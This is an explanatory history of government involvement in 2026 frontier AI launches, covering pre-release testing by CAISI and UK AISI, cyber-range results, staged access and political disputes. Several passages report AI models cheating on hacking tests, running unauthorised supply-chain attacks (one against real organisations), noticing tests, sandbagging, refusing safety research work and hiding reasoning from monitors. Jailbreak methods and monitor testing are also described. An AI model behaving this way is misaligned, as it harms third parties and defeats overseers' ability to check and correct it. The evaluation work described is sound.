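# Governments in the launch of frontier AI models: testing, access, withdrawal and approval

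## What a government can do in a model launch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Private companies build these models, and for some years each company decided for itself when to release a new one to people outside the company. In 2026 governments took a much larger part in that decision. Officials tested models before release, helped choose the first users, forced a released model offline, bought models for government use and pressed developers to accept audits. Most of this happened in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

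Governments are interested in frontier models largely because people could misuse them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in) in real software. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Both findings predate December 2025. Hacking became the top concern in April 2026, for reasons explained at the end of this history.

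Four agencies handle most of the government work on model launches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests models. By November 2026 it had been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as its NIST page shows; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models are good enough at hacking to fall under Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on early government access. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted in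 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that UK AISI, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers, though it has almost six times CAISI's funding.

Many other states are less equipped. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, looked for evidence of readiness in 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what models may do and controlling their deployment in fewer than 30% of them. This figure probably misses measures that governments have not disclosed.

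### From training to withdrawal

A launch starts with training. Developers gather an enormous body of text, images and other data, then process it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but needs refining before use. In post-training, the developers alternate further training with tests until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to a chat window, web access and other software. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can take part even at this stage if it has something the developer needs, such as money, computing power or classified knowledge of threats.

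The company may then use the model for its own projects. Outsiders see very little of this internal use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it among the main gaps in public knowledge. Officials can get involved only if the company tells them about it, voluntarily or because a law requires it to.

Pre-release testing comes next, in which an outside body examines the model before the public can use it. CAISI and UK AISI both do this under agreements with developers. A good result is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because test performance does not reliably predict real-world risk. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

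A company that is still worried about a model can choose staged release, giving it to a few selected users before the public. These early users are often trusted partners, organisations that usually get early access to defend computer systems. If a model can find holes in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need time to patch them before attackers have the same tool. A government can take part by helping to choose the partners.

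*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes general release to the public as one of several options. A company can also release a model gradually, restrict public access, or offer the model only through its own servers. The paper points to a 2025 European Commission framework that requires companies to give their reasons for going ahead. A government could go further and require a licence.

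After release, the developer watches how people use the model and fixes problems. Governments can also watch how it is used, and they can test released models. NIST lists an April 2026 CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

The last step is withdrawal, which most models reach only when a newer one replaces them. A company can withdraw a model by choice or because a government forces it to. The US government forced Anthropic to do so in June 2026 through export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.

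### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving useful answers to dangerous requests. The developer trains the model to refuse these requests. Separate programs called filters scan what users type and what the model writes, and block the worst of it. Staff also monitor accounts and shut down those that keep probing for ways around the safeguards.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, which is much worse because an attacker doesn't have to start again with each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that jailbreaking has become harder, but that rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps still sometimes works. The usual remedy is to combine several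 safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

A government tester therefore has to measure both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how much work it takes to get past them when they are on. Those unguarded capabilities are roughly what a successful jailbreaker or a thief would have. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (May 2026) reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps with the first measurement. Officials who know only one of the two answers may overreact to an ability that ordinary users cannot reach, or trust a filter that a patient amateur could get past in an afternoon.

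### Hosted models and published weights

A government's options after a model's release depend on where the model's weights are. Weights are numbers, set during training, that represent the strengths of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the company controls or rents, and users reach the model through an app or other software that connects to it. The company can send a fix to everyone at once, cut off one customer, or shut the model down entirely. A government that wants the model withdrawn needs to persuade or compel only one company.

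A company that publishes the weights gives all of this up. It can delete the download page, but people who have already copied the files still have them, and nobody can make them install an update. The safeguards can also be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections from a hosted model through the service that lets customers retrain it, but the host of such a model can close that service.

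Nearly everything a state can usefully do about an open model therefore has to happen before publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasizes decisions made before training, such as what data to include, because nobody can revise them afterwards. There is some evidence that this works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models with protections added later, though filtering may also remove some useful knowledge. Developers can also release weights in stages, giving auditors full access first, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staging, and monitoring after publication, among the problems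 that still need technical work.

A model is hard to supervise once its weights are public. Websites that host the files can remove versions that someone has modified for harm, but, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, but the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify it. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and to act later if necessary.

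Open models also limit what a withdrawal can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using 2025 data, put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, while the *Singapore Consensus* put the gap at only several months. If either is right, switching off a hosted model only temporarily keeps its abilities from being widely available. But both estimates concern general capability, and the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer.

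### The roles a state can take

A government can have any of seven roles in a model launch. It can hold several at once, and in 2026 the American government held most of them.

| Role | What the state does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Examines a model's abilities and safeguards, and reports to the developer or to other officials | Before release, sometimes after |
| Chooser of first users | Helps to decide which organisations get the model ahead of the public | Staged release |
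| Authority that can withdraw a model | Uses a legal power to stop a company from offering a released model, to everyone or to some users | After release |
| Customer | Buys access for its own agencies and sets terms by contract | Mostly after release |
| Co-developer | Puts its own money, data, computers or staff into building or adapting a model | Training and adaptation |
| Supervisor of company promises | Checks whether developers do what they have publicly undertaken to do | Throughout |
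| Licensor | Gives or refuses the permission without which a model may not go out | Before release |

People easily confuse testers with licensors because both examine a model before its public release. A licensor can refuse permission and enforce the refusal, but a tester's findings bind nobody. Transformer complained that no federal official or company has a legal duty to heed the conclusions of CAISI, whose technical staff have a strong reputation. De facto licensing falls between testing and licensing: no law requires permission, but developers in practice wait for it.

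A government can fill all of these roles except the last just by taking part in particular launches. Officials act on one named model at one moment, by running a test, agreeing a list of early users or phoning the company. Regulation sets a rule in advance for every developer that fits some description. This difference matters to developers because they can read a rule beforehand, plan for it and perhaps contest it in court, whereas officials' wishes about one model may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting, or not at all.

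A single agency may still both run tests and set standards. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story, offers the American road-safety agency as a comparison. That agency crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the results and then prescribes national standards based on what it has learned. CAISI does similar work on a voluntary basis. It evaluates particular companies' models under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. People who can measure a model's hacking ability are scarce, so hiring two sets of them would make little sense.

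A department can hold several roles without using what it learns in one to inform another. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also formally made the June decision against Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, CAISI had tested one of the models only days earlier, and its findings had little influence on the outcome.

### How governments came into it, 2023 to 2026

The arrangements began in 2023, when leading AI companies promised the administration of President Joe Biden to develop their models safely, securely and transparently, and to share details with a new body in the Commerce Department, the US AI Safety Institute. Britain founded an institute with the same purpose that year. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

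In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes two weaknesses in these agreements, which did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out the other frontier companies. The American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, according to a timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project.

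Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the safety institute into CAISI and described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The Congressional Research Service interprets the American change as a shift in focus from whether AI systems respect human values to cyberattacks and other security threats. The daily work changed less. In May 2026 CAISI was still testing models for much the same dangers (hacking, biological and chemical weapons) and still had no permanent legal standing, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

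On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of technology and security firms. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared unprecedented cybersecurity risks and more large-scale attacks that year. The model could find previously unknown flaws in common software faster than defenders could repair them. The next day, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the launch a departure from how companies had released closed frontier models.

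Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and the White House had to work out a position afterwards. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, helped lead the response. By early May the press was reporting that the administration might make pre-release review mandatory because of Mythos. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs, so all five leading American developers had now agreed to let the government examine models before release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which keeps the review voluntary. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed within the month.

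## Government testing before release

Government officials who test a model before release learn what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and, in some tests, how it behaves when its instructions leave room for misbehavior. Approving the release is a separate decision that belongs to a licensor, and UK AISI is not asking for the power to make it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A developer that gets a bad result can fix the model, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

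### How a test begins

A test starts with a voluntary agreement between the agency and the developer. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with the five leading American developers also provide for joint research and for testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably draw on secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. Specialists from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST did not say how many took place before a launch.

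UK AISI, a directorate of the British science department, began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, according to its own list of publications. It has since made arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and that December the two published a joint examination of OpenAI's o1. The cooperation continued after the change of administration in Washington. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models at hacking. But Britain has no legal right to any developer's model, and in September 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI might lose early access to the two companies' next releases.

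Even under an agreement, a developer can decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on and whether to send its own staff along with the model. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described earlier government tests as "a lot of hand holding", with the companies explaining what they expected the model to do. The official said that by May 2026 the government felt ready to test the model alone.

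Government testers who work without the developer's engineers may underrate a model, because the engineers know how to get the best performance out of it. But engineers who explain what to expect will tend to steer testers towards abilities the company already knows about, and the most useful thing an outside tester can find is an ability the company has missed.

### Hacking

Most of the detailed results that governments have published come from hacking tests. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

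These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to control completely, starting with initial exploration. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a network with industrial equipment. That failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

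Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4% of the expert-level exercises, so the jump was not limited to Anthropic. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had solved that test before.

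Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against good defences. It promised harder ranges.

The first of these, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The builders did not deliberately include a way in. Human experts spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, and they meant it to stay difficult for a long time.

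UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

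UK AISI attached several caveats to this result. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. The network was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's, with no cloud services or real users. The most serious caveat is that a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, so the test did not measure whether they could have broken in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so the mistake probably weakens the comparison between generations less than it weakens the claim about hardened networks.

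Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

That forecast rests on measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In July UK AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones and put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Frontier models are also improving faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7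 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, although nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Some people still think the alarm about Mythos was overdone. Epoch AI, a research group that collected the public evidence on the model, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker as a criticism of the tests, because testers often work with the safeguards off while the public gets the model with them on. The lack of a catastrophe might mean that the safeguards worked, or only that attackers take time to adopt new tools.

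### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

Tests of biological and chemical knowledge are more like school exams, because testers don't want a model to prove its ability by actually making a substance. They mainly aim to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first test from a partnership between CAISI and the data company Scale AI. Its questions are deliberately ambiguous, in that a method for making a useful substance may also be used to make a harmful one.

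Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the likely harm compared with the likely benefit. Still, answering chemistry questions correctly is some way from producing a working weapon, which DualChem does not measure.

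Other tests attack the safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so someone with the institute's skills could beat even the strongest filters of that time. Developers use findings like these to repair their models. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes repeated internal and external jailbreak testing, in which the company fixes what testers find and checks that old jailbreaks don't work on the new model.

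Removing dangerous material from the training data looked promising in research on open-weight models, but it has had mixed results in government testing. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models blocked the dangerous material without much harm to the rest, but the protection did not necessarily last after further training.

### Behaviour as an agent

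An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Testers of agents look for actions that nobody asked for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but some models often refused the work, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had supplied before release.

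In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks on simulated targets. These attacks reach victims through software or suppliers they trust. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Earlier OpenAI models carried out such attacks less often. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

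OpenAI described the same model quite differently. It said Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra was much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests. Both accounts can be true, since a model may behave better in office work and worse when set to hacking. Someone who read only the company's tests would not have learned about the hacking behaviour, which is a good argument for having a tester who doesn't work for the developer.

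Scoring agents is also harder than scoring answers. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on an agent that books a flight. The final booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake on the way, and only someone who reads every step will notice. Final results can also mislead in hacking tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that cheats can get a high score without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

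A government can also cause harm by testing agents. In August UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. The testers had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which the institute later investigated. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access, which is safer but makes a test less like a real attack.

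### From a result to a launch

Testers share their findings with the developer, and NIST lists voluntary product improvements as one purpose of CAISI's agreements. Other officials may also receive the results. The public sees only what the agency decides to publish, often after the company has announced the model. For example, UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

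Launches that a government test clearly changed are hard to find. The closest case came in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". The White House knew about the model's capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but the reporting does not tie the request to a particular CAISI finding. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence in the case of Anthropic's models that same month.

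OpenAI's own testing had a clearer effect. In August the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its internal safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No similar case is public for CAISI or UK AISI, but this is only weak evidence that their tests don't matter, because outsiders may never hear about a safeguard flaw that a tester finds and the company fixes before launch.

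### CAISI's money, leadership and silence

CAISI receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of what Britain spends on UK AISI, while Transformer estimates that Britain spends almost six times as much as the United States. By either estimate, the United States has a much smaller testing budget, although most of the leading developers are based there. UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when it was about six months old. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research fund in which it works with outside partners, had reached £27 million, more than CAISI's entire annual funding.

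GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attacks on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000 in total, estimated by multiplying the median cost by the number of runs. The expensive part was the five months that skilled people spent on the range, and CAISI has to compete for such people with companies that pay far more.

The AI-testing unit's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, was director at the time of the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

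CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Some accounts wrongly date the order to August, when members of Congress began to ask about it. White House officials also had CAISI remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing internally, and a little of its work still came out through partners, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI published in July.

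The order was part of a struggle over who should test models. Some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control, and complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to get more money and responsibility. The company had an interest in this because it had worked with CAISI for years, while security agencies might be more alarmed by its models and slow their release.

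By November CAISSI, as CAISI was now called, was reporting informally to a White House office, or its officials had at least been asked to, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. The story does not report any altered findings, but as long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice them.

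Some secrecy is justified, because models can learn the questions in a published test and a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers. But agencies can still publish the scores. UK AISI reports how many attempts succeeded, what they cost and what was wrong with the test, without explaining how to carry out the attacks. Under the executive order, by contrast, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders then cannot catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the standard.

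### Too little time, and models that notice

Testers usually have a model for only a short time. The draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days, and the signed version gives it up to 30. A run on Zero Energy can take two days, though testers can run several at once. Preparing the test is harder. If a new range takes five months to build, its designers have to start long before the model arrives and guess how strong it will be. UK AISI guessed wrong about Zero Energy. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," said its chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

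Test results also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI stopped each of Mythos Preview's attempts on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The model was still improving at that limit. Earlier work with the security firm Irregular had also found that tests with small budgets understate what recent models can do. A patient attacker with more money than the testers could therefore get further than the published score indicates.

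Models may also notice that they are being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness). Test environments can reveal more than their builders expect. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software, and took some steps to hide where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name and one staff member's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

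A model that knows it is being tested can behave well because of it, so Souly and colleagues' failure to confirm any sabotage is weaker evidence than it first appears. A model can also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. But a model cannot fake a 32-step attack without cheating, which testers should be able to detect by reading the record of the run. Once officials have checked for cheating, they can therefore learn much more from a success on a hacking test than from a failure.

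Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what it is doing. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI drew a related conclusion from its tests of GPT-6 Astra and called for ways of checking models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

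### Models that stay inside the company

Testing before release does not cover a model that the company never releases. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. If only the company's own staff use a model, there is no handover date from which to count back the 30 days.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a model that it had no plans to release, which it called Model 2, in a report covered by Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. They found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to offer to anyone.

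In November Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and frightened people are more likely to call a reporter, so the story is better evidence of a serious dispute than of how many employees hold each view. The claim about unreleased models is easier to believe, because Anthropic had already described one of its own.

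Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk that the public will misuse it, but doesn't stop the model from acting badly on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

Governments see a little of this internal use, but only when a company invites them. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and Souly and colleagues set their study in a simulated AI company because sabotage inside a real one could do damage long before any launch. UK AISI also attacks the systems companies use to monitor their own agents, to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them. In October it wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

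Some of the people Mills spoke to would go further and never release the strongest models, giving outsiders only the products those models help make. A government that tested only those products would never examine the models themselves.

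## Governments choosing the first users

Trusted access is early use of a model by trusted partners during a staged release. These partners often get a version with looser safeguards, because the filters that stop a criminal from writing an attack also stop a security engineer from checking whether a flaw is real. Their head start ends at general release, but they may keep the looser version for as long as the company offers it.

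A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, shows why defenders need the head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. An attacker with the same model could have used the flaw that day, while the maintainers had to confirm the report, write a fix and persuade people to install it.

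Governments can have more or less say over who gets a frontier model first. The company may choose the first users alone, choose them and tell officials who they are, or need officials to approve each one. Outsiders can find it hard to tell notification from approval, because an official who sees the list can still object, and a company that wants the government's goodwill may quietly remove that user.

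### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive hacking abilities with American officials, but it described the choice of partners as its own.

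On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month the administration was opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

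Officials gave two reasons, security and computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, and others thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The NSA was already using Mythos, so the government may have been protecting its own access. An Anthropic spokesperson denied there was a shortage, telling Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations.

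On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. It doesn't explain whether officials had dropped their objection or won something in return. The timing suggests that Anthropic waited about a month because of the objection, although no legal order required it to. Security checks on the new partners may have taken some of that time.

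### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI faced a more direct request later in June, less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners first. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

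The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to Quartz (2026). It covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI didn't name the organisations.

Accounts differ on who chose the first users of GPT‑5.6. The day before the public announcement, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*. In the announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was starting, at the government's request, with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This suggests that OpenAI picked the partners and then informed officials.

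OpenAI's executives were franker with reporters that Friday, describing the first users as customers whom the government had approved (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI sent officials a list of names, and they gave feedback on it. WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that the executives couldn't explain how the White House reached its decisions. A White House official later denied that the government gives companies permission to release models.

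These accounts mostly fit together if OpenAI proposed the names and officials commented on them. None mentions a customer that officials rejected, or one that OpenAI admitted over an objection, so it is unclear what happened when officials disliked a name. Altman's public complaint suggests that OpenAI needed their approval. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. He would have had little to complain about if OpenAI had only sent officials its list for information. But blaming Washington was also a convenient way to explain a delay to impatient customers. On balance, the government seems to have approved the users in practice, though no law required OpenAI to ask.

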